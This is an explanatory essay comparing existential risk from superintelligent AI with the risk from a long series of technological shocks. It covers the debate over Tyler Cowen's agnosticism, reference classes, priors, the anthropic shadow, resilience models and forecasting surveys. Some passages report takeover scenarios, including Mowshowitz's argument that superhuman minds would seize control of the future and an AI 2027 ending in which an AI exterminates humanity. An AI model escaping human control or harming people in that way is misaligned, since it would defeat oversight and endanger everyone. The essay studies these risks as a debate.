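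Adaptation usually begins with a visible failure, and accumulating damage may not produce one in time. Kate Vredenburgh makes this point against fellow philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who estimate humanity's chances of surviving powerful AI by listing ways it could happen. In one of these, technical obstacles stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. Vredenburgh objects that this rules out only decisive disasters, because weaker systems could together still undermine society. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of stalling in this way, and ordinary AI would then have a 10% chance of causing a permanent collapse. The chance that AI stalls and humanity survives is then 27%.

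In another survival story, an accident frightens governments into banning dangerous AI. Vredenburgh finds this plausible for decisive risk but less so for accumulative risk, and compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Before 2008, banks held less and less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. The system looked sound until it was close to breaking. Since then, central banks have used stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh suggests developing similar tests for AI's effects on society.

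Accumulating harm is also hard to prevent with the precautionary principle, under which, roughly, governments should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that one more AI system in a hospital or a tax office adds almost no risk and brings a clear benefit, so the principle allows it. It might not allow thousands of such systems together, and it doesn't specify whether a government should judge them individually or as a group.

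## Does ignorance of the future make catastrophe more or less likely?

Any precautionary rule requires some idea of how likely the harm is, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a radically new technology. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks this ignorance is a reason to worry less about extinction. His critics disagree, and some think it is a reason to worry more.

### Cowen's argument

Cowen set out his view in 2023 on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. The argument has five steps:

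1. Nobody at the start of printing, or of the fossil-fuel era, had any real idea of the changes to come.
2. AI is also a radical technology, so nobody can predict its longer-term effects either.
3. Every specific scenario, including human extinction, is therefore a distant possibility.
4. The stability of recent decades is ending anyway, so stasis is not on offer.
5. People should therefore go ahead with AI, which at least gives them something in return for the upheaval.

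Cowen expects severe disruption. He argues that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble, protected by their country's power and from radical technological change. He thinks AI is ending that bubble and hardly anyone is ready. He compares AI to the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also contributed to religious wars and spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Despite these harms, he would still accept the press "in a heartbeat".

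He also suspects that people who argue about an open future for long become too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a transformed society would hold together. He recommends "radical agnosticism", though he supports AI safety research and has funded some.

Cowen is roughly right that people predict the social effects of inventions badly. But he also predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and he can't know this if nobody can forecast the long-term effects of a radical technology. His inference from "nobody can predict the effects" to "extinction is a distant possibility" is even weaker, and most of his critics attacked it.

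### Three ways to fill the gap

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who later helped write *AI 2027*, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is reasoning that because nobody knows how something will go, it will go well. The charge is a little unfair to Cowen, who expects a great deal to go badly, but he does conclude that extinction is too unlikely to worry about much, and ignorance alone cannot justify that conclusion. Alexander considered three ways to complete the argument.

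Perhaps Cowen is relying on a low *base rate*, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. The argument would be that things rarely kill all of humanity, so people need strong evidence before expecting AI to do it, and nobody has such evidence. Alexander asks what people would think if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. No such ship has come before, so people couldn't say how often they kill everyone, but they wouldn't conclude that this one was safe.

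Cowen may mean that there are so many possible outcomes that each is unlikely. If extinction is one of a hundred, its probability might seem to be 1%. Alexander answers that the aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or traders who want uranium, and that anyone could make the ship seem safer by inventing more stories. The stories are not equally specific or equally likely. Even if a hundred scenarios were equally likely, the risk would depend on how many ended in catastrophe. If thirty did, the risk would be 30%, even though each scenario was a distant possibility.

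Cowen might also mean that people should treat a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this to early statements that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people. It did spread between people, and there had been no evidence that it couldn't.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is no better. He wrote that if you know nothing about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. If you know nothing about whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone rich or do neither, the rule gives each outcome a probability of 50%. But the three outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities can't total more than 100%. Alexander makes a better point when he says that "distant possibility" might mean 1% or 33%, and that Cowen should say which.

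### Whether extinction is a specific scenario

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with Cowen about the AI systems of 2023 and almost every other technology, but not about superhuman AI. He denied that extinction through it is one narrow story among many, because he thinks the outcome doesn't depend on the details. He argued that minds that think better and faster than people, and that can copy themselves, would take control of the future one way or another, and that most of what they might then do would leave no place for humans.

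His best example is fire. No early human could have foreseen steam engines, but an intelligent observer might have predicted that a species with fire would dominate other species and destroy much of what those species needed. A broad prediction can be reliable even when detailed predictions are impossible. Deep Blue's victory at chess, for example, was easier to predict than its individual moves.

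Mowshowitz is less convincing when he says that most possible minds, or most possible arrangements of matter, would be bad for people. Like the argument about a hundred scenarios, this counts possibilities without considering how likely each one is. Engineers train AI on human writing and reject versions that behave badly, so the minds they produce are not a random sample. These methods may not be enough to prevent a bad outcome, but only evidence about training can show whether they are.

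Cowen complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz had not reasoned historically or dealt with competition from China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, tried to do both. He agreed that the uncertainty was tremendous, that no particular scenario deserved much weight, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. But he pointed to false alarms in the early Cold War that might have started an accidental nuclear war. Governments want reliable control over their missiles without having to predict which accident might launch one. Likewise, the case for reliable control over powerful AI does not depend on any one story about how people would lose that control.

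### What survives of Cowen's case

Cowen's position is stronger as a claim about how much arguments should move people. Suppose clever writers would produce a persuasive case for extinction 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it weren't. Someone who began with an estimate of 2% should raise it only to about 3% after hearing such a case. The case is weaker evidence than it seems because writers would often produce one even if the danger weren't real.

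This discount applies equally to persuasive arguments that AI will be safe. It also doesn't justify starting at 2%. Someone who started at 30% should move to 39% on hearing the same case. Agnosticism therefore keeps people close to the estimates they had before hearing the arguments. Anyone whom clever arguments have convinced that extinction is nearly certain, or that it is impossible, should move back toward their earlier estimate.

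*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* raises another problem for Cowen's conclusion. It distinguishes people who think the risk from AI is negligible from people who think it is substantial but that we should ignore it. An agnostic like Cowen can't consistently be sure that the risk is negligible. To recommend going ahead, he therefore needs his claim that stasis isn't possible, since a substantial risk may be worth taking if every alternative is also dangerous.

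Cowen has kept to that claim. In March 2026 he argued in The Free Press that America's rivals would not slow down even if the American government did. Asked later that year what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much". Alexander has moved partly towards him. In June 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he guessed that a 30-year pause would carry about a 15% chance of humanity destroying itself by other means, compared with the 20% he now gives for AI. He still favours a pause, especially a short one, and sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a good one in time. Alexander and Cowen agree that waiting has dangers, but disagree about how large they are and whether governments can wait at all.

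Cowen still expects upheaval. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* that Cowen thinks adjusting to a new reality will be a bigger problem than mass unemployment. Cowen also signed a statement, which the Cato Institute discussed, saying that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and displace workers on a large scale.

### A test with money

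Cowen thinks people's investments show what they expect. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he advises anyone who fears AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out if share prices fall far enough. Most people who fear AI don't, and he suspects they actually expect some significant harm but no disaster.

He was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to greatly enrich the economy but sees a real chance that it will kill everyone. Betting against the market would lose money if AI enriched the economy and be pointless if it killed everyone. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) similarly says he knows people worried about AI safety who advise betting heavily on shares rising fast, because they expect AI to transform the economy whether or not it later proves fatal.

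Cowen replies that most bad scenarios include a period of visible trouble in which put options would pay off. That is plausible if repeated technological shocks wear society down, but much less so if the end comes suddenly. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) retells, in order to criticize it, one ending of *AI 2027* in which the Dow Jones index passes one million before the AI exterminates humanity. Someone who bought put options every year in that scenario would have lost their money each time. Cowen's test is therefore better at detecting fear of a slow collapse than fear of a hard takeoff.

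### Inventions and successor species

People usually choose a starting estimate by looking for a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. Alexander offers two for AI. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, and none has killed humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But about a dozen times, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*. Alexander says the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk of about 100%.

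Laplace's rule of succession, a simple correction for small samples, adds one imaginary case of each outcome. A hundred harmless inventions then give a risk of 1 in 102, or about 1%, for the next invention. Twelve fatal successions out of twelve give a risk of 13 in 14, or about 93%, for the next succession. The estimates for AI differ only because the first treats it as another invention and the second as another succession.

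The successor class is weaker evidence than Alexander's summary suggests. No earlier species deliberately built its successor, tested it or had any say in what it was like. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived in the same part of East Africa for several hundred thousand years, which doesn't suggest a quick extermination. Neanderthals interbred with modern humans. And where one species gradually evolved into another, the older one disappeared without anyone killing it. Still, *Homo sapiens* is the only human species left, and gorillas and chimpanzees survive largely where people allow them to.

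The class of inventions has a different weakness, because a superintelligent machine could pursue aims of its own, whereas a printing press does nothing until somebody uses it. Even a person who is 90% confident that AI belongs with ordinary inventions, and gives the successor class the remaining 10%, arrives at a risk of about 10%. Alexander's original estimate of 33% corresponds to a weight of about 35% on the successor class. These figures depend on how well the two classes are chosen, but they show that a modest doubt about whether AI is like ordinary inventions can matter more than the entire record of past inventions.

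The problem is much milder for an ordinary technological shock. A new chemical or communications device is clearly an invention rather than a new species, so the record of inventions is the natural place to start.

Choosing single examples instead of classes doesn't help. In 2024 Scott Alexander responded on Astral Codex Ten to the argument that people once feared coffee and were wrong, so fears about AI are wrong too. He pointed out that people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. False alarms would hold a lesson only if someone showed that they are more common than ignored warnings, and he doubts that anybody has. He admitted that his own side makes a similar mistake when it cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power the day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, because one failed denial doesn't show that others will fail. Even the coffee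 example is doubtful, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and some coffee houses did.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI progress must level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument for placing the limit just below human ability. That is correct, but not knowing the limit is no reason to place it far above human ability either.

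### What a hundred harmless inventions prove

If every invention has the same unknown chance of being ruinous, a forecaster can start with a *prior*, which spreads belief over the possible values of that chance, and revise it as the record of inventions grows. One convenient family of priors is Beta(1, b), in which a larger b means more confidence that the chance is small. If b is 1, every value from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, so the first invention has a 50% chance of being ruinous. If b is 1000, the first invention's chance is about 0.1%.

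After k harmless inventions, the probability that the next one is also harmless is

(b + k)/(b + k + 1)

If it is, k rises by one, so the probability for the following invention is (b + k + 1)/(b + k + 2). Multiplying n such fractions cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, leaving (b + k)/(b + k + n). The probability that at least one of the next n inventions is ruinous is therefore

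n/(b + k + n)

| Harmless inventions so far | Chance that one of the next 20 is ruinous, b = 1 | Chance that one of the next 20 is ruinous, b = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 16.5% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.20% | 0.18% |

After a hundred harmless inventions, the two forecasters' risk estimates still differ by a factor of about nine. The record has greatly lowered the estimate of the forecaster who began with b at 1, but has hardly changed the other's, because b and k enter the formula only as a sum. Setting b at 1000 therefore has nearly the same effect as having already watched a thousand harmless inventions. Someone who cites the record and concludes that the risk is below 2% is relying mostly on a belief they held before seeing it.

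Neither prior is obviously right. It would have been absurd to give the first stone axe an even chance of ending humanity, but a prior worth a thousand safe inventions also needs a justification. Counting minor inventions doesn't show which prior to use, because it adds to the number of future inventions as well as past ones. With 10,000 past inventions and 2,000 to come, the first prior gives a 16.7% chance of catastrophe and the second, with b at 1000, gives 15.4%. The second estimate is now far higher than before, although only the method of counting has changed, so the size of b has to suit whatever counts as one invention.

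The formula also assumes that future inventions are no more dangerous than past ones. Hardly anything invented before 1900 could have killed everybody, so the safety of those inventions is little evidence about the danger of engineered germs. If only ten of the hundred inventions were powerful enough to be informative, the risk over the next twenty would be 65% with b at 1 and 1.9% with b at 1000.

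Uncertainty about the true rate makes catastrophe somewhat less likely over a long series of inventions, but the effect is far smaller than the one Cowen needs. A thousand inventions, each with a known and independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being ruinous, carry a 63% risk. If one in a thousand is only the average of a forecaster's guesses, spread out as in the Beta prior with b at 999, the risk falls to 50%. It falls because much of the average comes from the possibility that inventions are unusually dangerous. In that case several of the thousand would be ruinous, but the first would already have done the damage.

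### Why survivors always see a clean record

Anyone who looks back on human history will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous the past was, because extinction would have left nobody to do so. This raises the question of whether humanity's survival so far is any evidence that the risk of extinction is low.

Even as ordinary evidence, survival can prove less than people think. The podcaster Liron Shapira objects to treating the nuclear age as a triumph, and suggests that the risk of nuclear war is about 1% a year. At that rate, the world would have had a 44% chance of avoiding nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945. Avoiding it for this long is therefore only about twice as likely with no risk as with a 1% annual risk.

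The evidence may be weaker still because only survivors can observe it. If each invention had a 2% chance of killing everyone on a planet, about 133 of a thousand such planets would still have inhabitants after a hundred inventions. On another thousand planets, where inventions never kill everyone, all would still have inhabitants. The survivors on both kinds of planet would see the same clean record. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this kind of bias an "anthropic shadow" and argued that it makes people underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented them from existing.

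But the record may still count as evidence. Only 133 of the 1,133 inhabited planets are dangerous, so a survivor who does not know which kind they live on should put the chance that it is dangerous at about 12%, instead of 50%. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen, all of whom fire and miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe a hit, but would still have good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

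Philosophers disagree about how far such examples apply to humanity. Both kinds of planet exist in the example, but in reality inventions may be dangerous everywhere or nowhere. If the universe contains many civilizations, some will survive in either case. Some philosophers hold that being among the survivors is then no evidence about which case is true. Others hold that it is evidence for the safer universe, because that universe has more survivors, but anyone who reasons this way must also favour any theory that implies more people, however extravagant the theory.

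A family example suggests that the record should count as some evidence. A woman born in 1940 existed before the superpowers had thousands of warheads, so she can treat her survival as evidence, much as the prisoner can. Her granddaughter, born in 2000, might never have existed if there had been a war. They have read the same history, and it would be strange if their birth dates required them to disagree about how dangerous the Cold War was.

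Arguments from one's own place in history can also lead to odd conclusions. In his 2026 list of opinions, Alexander gives a 66% chance that the singularity is closely connected with our living in a simulation. He reasons that later civilizations would simulate the period around the singularity more than any other, so people living near it are probably simulated. He lists "Too weird" as an objection.

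Researchers can sometimes avoid the selection problem by using evidence that does not depend on human survival. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark argued in 2005 that if cosmic accidents often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, so they inferred that such accidents happen to a given planet less than once in a billion years. Nobody can estimate the risk from inventions this way without finding other civilizations.

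Selection matters much less for disasters that leave survivors. If an invention had killed a third of humanity, billions of people would have remained to record it, so the absence of any such event is fairly good evidence that recoverable catastrophes of this kind are unlikely. It is also indirect evidence that extinction is unlikely, as long as inventions that could kill everyone usually cause smaller disasters first. Engineered germs probably would, because there are many more ways to cause a serious outbreak than to kill everyone. A hard takeoff might not, since its first large failure could cause extinction. The absence of past disasters is therefore better evidence that people can survive a series of technological shocks than that they would survive a hard takeoff.

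## Comparing the two risks in numbers

A long series of shocks can be as dangerous as a single endpoint even if each shock is very unlikely to be ruinous. Suppose every shock has the same probability q of ruining civilization, whatever the earlier shocks did. People then survive n shocks with probability (1 − q)^n. If an endpoint is ruinous with probability P, the series matches it when (1 − q)^n equals 1 − P, which gives

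n = ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − q)

| Risk from the endpoint (P) | Shocks needed if q is 0.1% | Shocks needed if q is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 105 | 21 |
| 50% | 693 | 138 |

The answer depends heavily on q, the chance that any one shock causes a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. After a hundred harmless inventions, it is defensible to estimate the risk of the next one at about 1% or at about 0.1%. Matching the risk of a singularity with a 10% chance of catastrophe would take about 10 shocks at 1% each, or 105 at 0.1%.

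The comparison also depends on how people count shocks. One person may treat the smartphone as a single shock, while another divides it into the touchscreen phone, the app store and mobile social media. This triples the number of shocks without making the world more dangerous, so each part must carry about a third of the risk on average. Shocks can also differ in how dangerous they are. One with a 5% chance of being ruinous adds about as much risk as 51 with a 0.1% chance each. If a few inventions carry most of the danger, the series closely resembles a single endpoint that nobody has identified.

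The formula also leaves out time. At one shock a year, 105 shocks would take about a century. If superintelligence arrived in three years, only three shocks would come before it, and each would need about a 3.5% chance of being ruinous to match a 10% risk from superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have a reason to worry less about other inventions, at least until it arrives.

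### Shocks that come before people have recovered

The formula assumes that a society is as strong after surviving a shock as it was before. Suppose instead that a society's resilience starts at 100, falls by 20 with each shock, and recovers by 4 points a year, up to 100. The society collapses if its resilience falls below 40. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured a society's resilience on such a scale.

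If shocks come every five years, people regain all 20 points each time, and society can withstand the series indefinitely. If they come every two years, people regain only 8 points between shocks, so each shock leaves resilience 12 points lower than the last one did. Resilience falls to 80 after the first shock, then to 68, 56 and 44, and society collapses when the fifth shock takes it to 32.

| Years between shocks | What happens |
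|---|---|
| 5 or more | People recover fully every time |
| 4 | Collapse at the twelfth shock, 44 years after the first |
| 3 | Collapse at the seventh shock, 18 years after the first |
| 2 | Collapse at the fifth shock, 8 years after the first |
| 1 | Collapse at the fourth shock, 3 years after the first |

In accumulative risk, how often shocks come can matter more than the size of any one shock. A 40-point shock once a decade does no lasting harm, but 10-point shocks every year cause collapse at the tenth.

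Real shocks don't come at regular intervals. If 20-point shocks came at random, still averaging one every five years, some would fall close together, and society would last about 56 years on average. So a rate that is safe when shocks are evenly spaced may not be safe when their timing is random.

The model is pessimistic in that people learn nothing from each shock. If they learned enough from each one to make the next 10% less damaging, they would survive the series with a shock every two years, although resilience would drop to about 41 before recovering. COVID-19 is mixed evidence on whether people learn this well, since medicine came out of the pandemic stronger but political cooperation probably did not. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that several vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected the first to take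 at least two. But people united against the virus for only a few months before old political divisions returned, and Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized a distinction that helps explain why people disagree about pace. A *state risk* comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent in it. A *step risk* comes from moving into a new condition, and its size generally does not depend on how long the move takes. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. It suggests AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

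A series of inventions fits both descriptions. Each invention is a step, with its own dangers when people first build and use it, but a world that keeps inventing is also in a risky state. If it produces one new technology a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of being ruinous, it faces a 0.1% risk every year for as long as it keeps inventing.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models how faster progress affects each kind of risk. In its simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. A society that passes through a dangerous level twice as fast spends half as long there and runs about half the risk. In a second model, the yearly risk depends on the pace of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the pace multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the length of the dangerous period, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1).

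| Value of ζ | What it describes | Effect of doubling the pace on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pure state risk | Halves it |
| 1 | A fixed risk for each invention, however fast they come | None |
| 2 | Inventions that are more dangerous when they come close together | Doubles it |

The simplest form of Bostrom's urn belongs in the middle row, because drawing the same balls faster brings any disaster forward but does not make it more likely. The resilience model belongs with the bottom row and is a more extreme case, because a moderate increase in pace turns a harmless series of shocks into a fatal one.

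Stopping altogether also has opposite effects under the two kinds of risk. It is the worst choice under state risk, because a society that stays at a dangerous level of technology faces the same risk every year until a catastrophe happens. If the risk comes only from new inventions, stopping is the safest choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the early hazards of biotechnology again.

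Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that progress makes people richer, and that richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Risk might therefore rise and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have. But the gain from hurrying may be small. In one of their examples, a society faces a yearly risk of about 0.1%. Leaping ten years ahead raises its chance of long-run survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65%. In a revised version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

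According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticized a 2020 version of this argument because risk in its model came from consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model, in which technology drives the risk, avoids this criticism. The model still assumes that governments spend sensibly on safety. They admit that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster progress, and that their result applies to speeding up all technology together. A burst of progress in making germs, without equal progress in detecting them, could easily raise the risk.

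For superintelligence, the choice is often between hurrying and waiting. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, explains that Bostrom thought the state risk of remaining in a world without advanced AI was low compared with the step risk of building it. Anyone who agrees should be willing to wait if waiting makes the step safer. Scott Alexander guessed that a 30-year pause would carry a 15% risk, which is about 0.54% a year if spread evenly, or about 5% over ten years. A ten-year pause would therefore reduce the total risk only if it lowered the risk from AI, which he put at 20%, to below about 15.6%. If the state risk were 0.1% a year, the risk from AI would only have to fall below about 19.2%.

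Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that the danger from a step ends once people have taken it. Scientists completed this step in 1945, but the danger has lasted 81 years, rising and falling with politics. In his 2024 talk, Ord judged that the danger had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to lapse, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.

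Superintelligence might likewise become a lasting danger. People who survived the first superhuman machine would still be at risk from the second, unless they used the first to control its successors or agreed not to build any more. Those who call AI a step risk usually assume a quick outcome, in which people either lose control for good or are protected afterwards by a well-behaved machine. If neither happens, the arrival of superintelligence would begin another risky state.

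### Turchin's model of a dangerous decade

Most of these calculations keep the danger of each shock constant, but *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (Shovelain and Turchin, 2018) lets it grow. It starts from the same formula as *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, in which n actors each have a chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year, so the risk over t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(nt). It then adds three kinds of growth: cheaper equipment puts dangerous technology into more hands, the technology becomes more powerful, and new types of danger appear.

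In their main example, only the number of actors grows, as e^(0.5t) with t in years, and each actor has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. By their formula, the cumulative risk is 1.4% in year 10, 14% in year 14 and 99% in year 20. They call years 10 to 20 the "dangerous decade" and thought it could start as early as the 2020s. The starting numbers matter little, since cutting each actor's annual chance of causing a catastrophe tenfold delays the rise by only about five years.

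The paper is an unfinished draft, with incomplete equations and the authors' queries to each other still in the text. Its main example contains a mistake. The formula multiplies the current number of actors by the number of years so far, as if there had been that many actors from the start. An author asks about this step in one of the queries. Adding up the actors year by year gives a risk of 36% in year 20 instead of 99%. Shovelain and Turchin also describe the number of actors as doubling every two years, but e^(0.5t) doubles every 1.4 years. With both corrections, the risk still rises alarmingly fast, but it takes about 16 years to climb from 1.4% to 99%.

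In a more extreme version, each actor also becomes more dangerous, and catastrophe goes from very unlikely to almost certain in under three years. The growth rule cannot hold for long in this version, because it soon gives each actor a yearly probability of causing catastrophe above 100%.

The model's greatest weakness is that it leaves out defense. If better vaccines and monitoring halved p every time the number of actors doubled, the yearly risk would not rise. Shovelain and Turchin compare biotechnology to computing, where the output of malicious software grew from about one virus a year around 1980 to a million items a day in the 2010s. But computer defenses also improved, so the comparison is better evidence that attacks will grow than that catastrophe is certain, though human bodies may be harder to defend than computers.

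Shovelain and Turchin suggest that smaller disasters should usually come before larger ones, and that one of them might halt technological progress before anyone could cause extinction. However, if the number of actors grew very fast, many smaller disasters might happen at once and together amount to a global catastrophe.

In the model, the difference between a series of shocks and a singularity is less clear. Thousands of separate actors, acting without a plan, could produce a danger that appears within a few years and looks in hindsight like a single sudden change. It would still be harder to anticipate than a superintelligent machine, because its timing depends on how quickly attack outpaces defence, which nobody has measured.

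### What forecasters have estimated

The best-known estimates that allow a direct comparison come from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses them in detail. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values), about 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made risks, and about 1 in 50 from other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology and permanent dystopias. His total for all causes was 1 in 6.

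These are Ord's own best guesses after years of research, and they allow for the efforts he expects people to make against each danger. He puts the risk from AI at three times the risk from everything unforeseen. His figure for the unforeseen equals the combined risk from about 34 independent shocks, each with a q of 0.1%, or one shock every three years for a century.

The comparison changes if shocks include inventions that people can already name. Ord also gave engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance. If these risks are independent, engineered pandemics, other human-made risks and unforeseen ones total about 8.4%, not far below the 10% for AI. That total slightly overstates the danger from inventions, because Ord's "other" category includes aliens and microbes brought back from other planets.

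Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could then be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and the unforeseen risk from about 1% to 10%, so the ranges overlap. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds even this margin surprisingly narrow and points out that Ord did not make clear which dangers his AI figure covers. If the figure includes a gradual shift to a world run by machines, part of it should be counted under gradual harms rather than under a singularity.

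Others think his numbers are far too high. *Critical Review of The Precipice*, by James Fodor, disputes several of them and puts the chance of AI causing extinction by 2120 at 0.0005%. Extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, but that explains little of the 20,000-fold difference between the two estimates. If Fodor is right, a single invention with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction would be 200 times as likely to do so as AI.

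In 2024 Ord said that none of his risk estimates for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI had changed much. He thought the climate risk had fallen and the nuclear risk had risen, but saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. He did not revise his estimate for unforeseen risks. Two of his reasons for hope about AI have since weakened. He noted that language models were not inherently agents and that, because they learned from human writing, their abilities might level off near the human level. Companies now use them as agents to do research, and AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

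Estimates from groups differ almost as much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Forecasters worked first alone and then in teams, giving written reasons for their numbers, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers correctly. This encourages careful thought about other views, but a forecaster can guess colleagues' opinions well and still be wrong about what will happen.

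The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, at 4% against 2.13%. But they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% against 0.074% for nuclear weapons. Which risk is greater can therefore depend on whether the question is about a recoverable disaster or the end of humanity. The AI experts were much more worried about AI, giving it a 12% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity and a 3% chance of causing extinction.

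*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so their records so far do not show which side to trust. In a smaller project in 2023, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If each shock had a 0.1% chance of causing such a catastrophe (q = 0.1%), it would take 223 shocks to match the worried group's estimate of the danger from AI, but only one or two to match the sceptics'.

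*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June, comes closest to comparing the risk from AI with all other risks. It asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, given different speeds of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, while in the slow one it is still only a capable assistant.

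| Forecast | Risk from AI | Risk from all causes |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 17% |
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022: more than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2.13% | 9.05% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress: more than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | 15% |

In 2026, the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow. They put the risk from AI by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario. Forecasters now expect much faster AI progress than they did then, which makes the rapid scenario more relevant.

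These figures still don't isolate shocks from new inventions. The risk from other causes includes old dangers such as nuclear war and natural pandemics. AI may also be involved in disasters that have little to do with a singularity, and some forecasters found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without AI because it was becoming so involved in every danger. An AI-designed germ released by a terrorist would count towards the risk from AI, even though it would be a technological shock rather than a machine taking control.

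Both experts and superforecasters expected smaller shocks. The typical expert gave a 62% chance, and the typical superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Some thought such events would frighten governments into acting before a catastrophe became possible, while others expected progress to be too rapid for governments to act in time.

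### Why nobody has a good number for the unforeseen

The institute's published figures include no separate estimate for unforeseen risks. The superforecasters put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, but their figures for AI, nuclear weapons, germs and natural causes add up to only about 0.47%. The remaining half a percentage point could reflect a fear of dangers nobody has named.

The gap between the total and the sum of the named risks may not reflect belief in unnamed dangers, because these figures are medians, and the median total need not equal the sum of the medians. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 1% chance of causing extinction and nuclear war zero, another gives nuclear war 1% and AI zero, and a third thinks extinction impossible. The median is zero for each risk, but the median total is 1%, even though none of the three believes in an unnamed danger. The institute also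 asked about total risk separately instead of calculating it from the parts.

Asking forecasters directly about the risk from unknown technologies would bring other problems. They can break down the risk from a known technology by asking when people will build it, who will use it and what could go wrong. They can't do this for an unknown one, so they have to rely on the record of earlier inventions or on intuition. It would also be hard to settle afterwards whether a disaster had been unforeseen, because after almost any disaster somebody can find a novel or an obscure paper that described something similar, as Forster's story described something like the internet.

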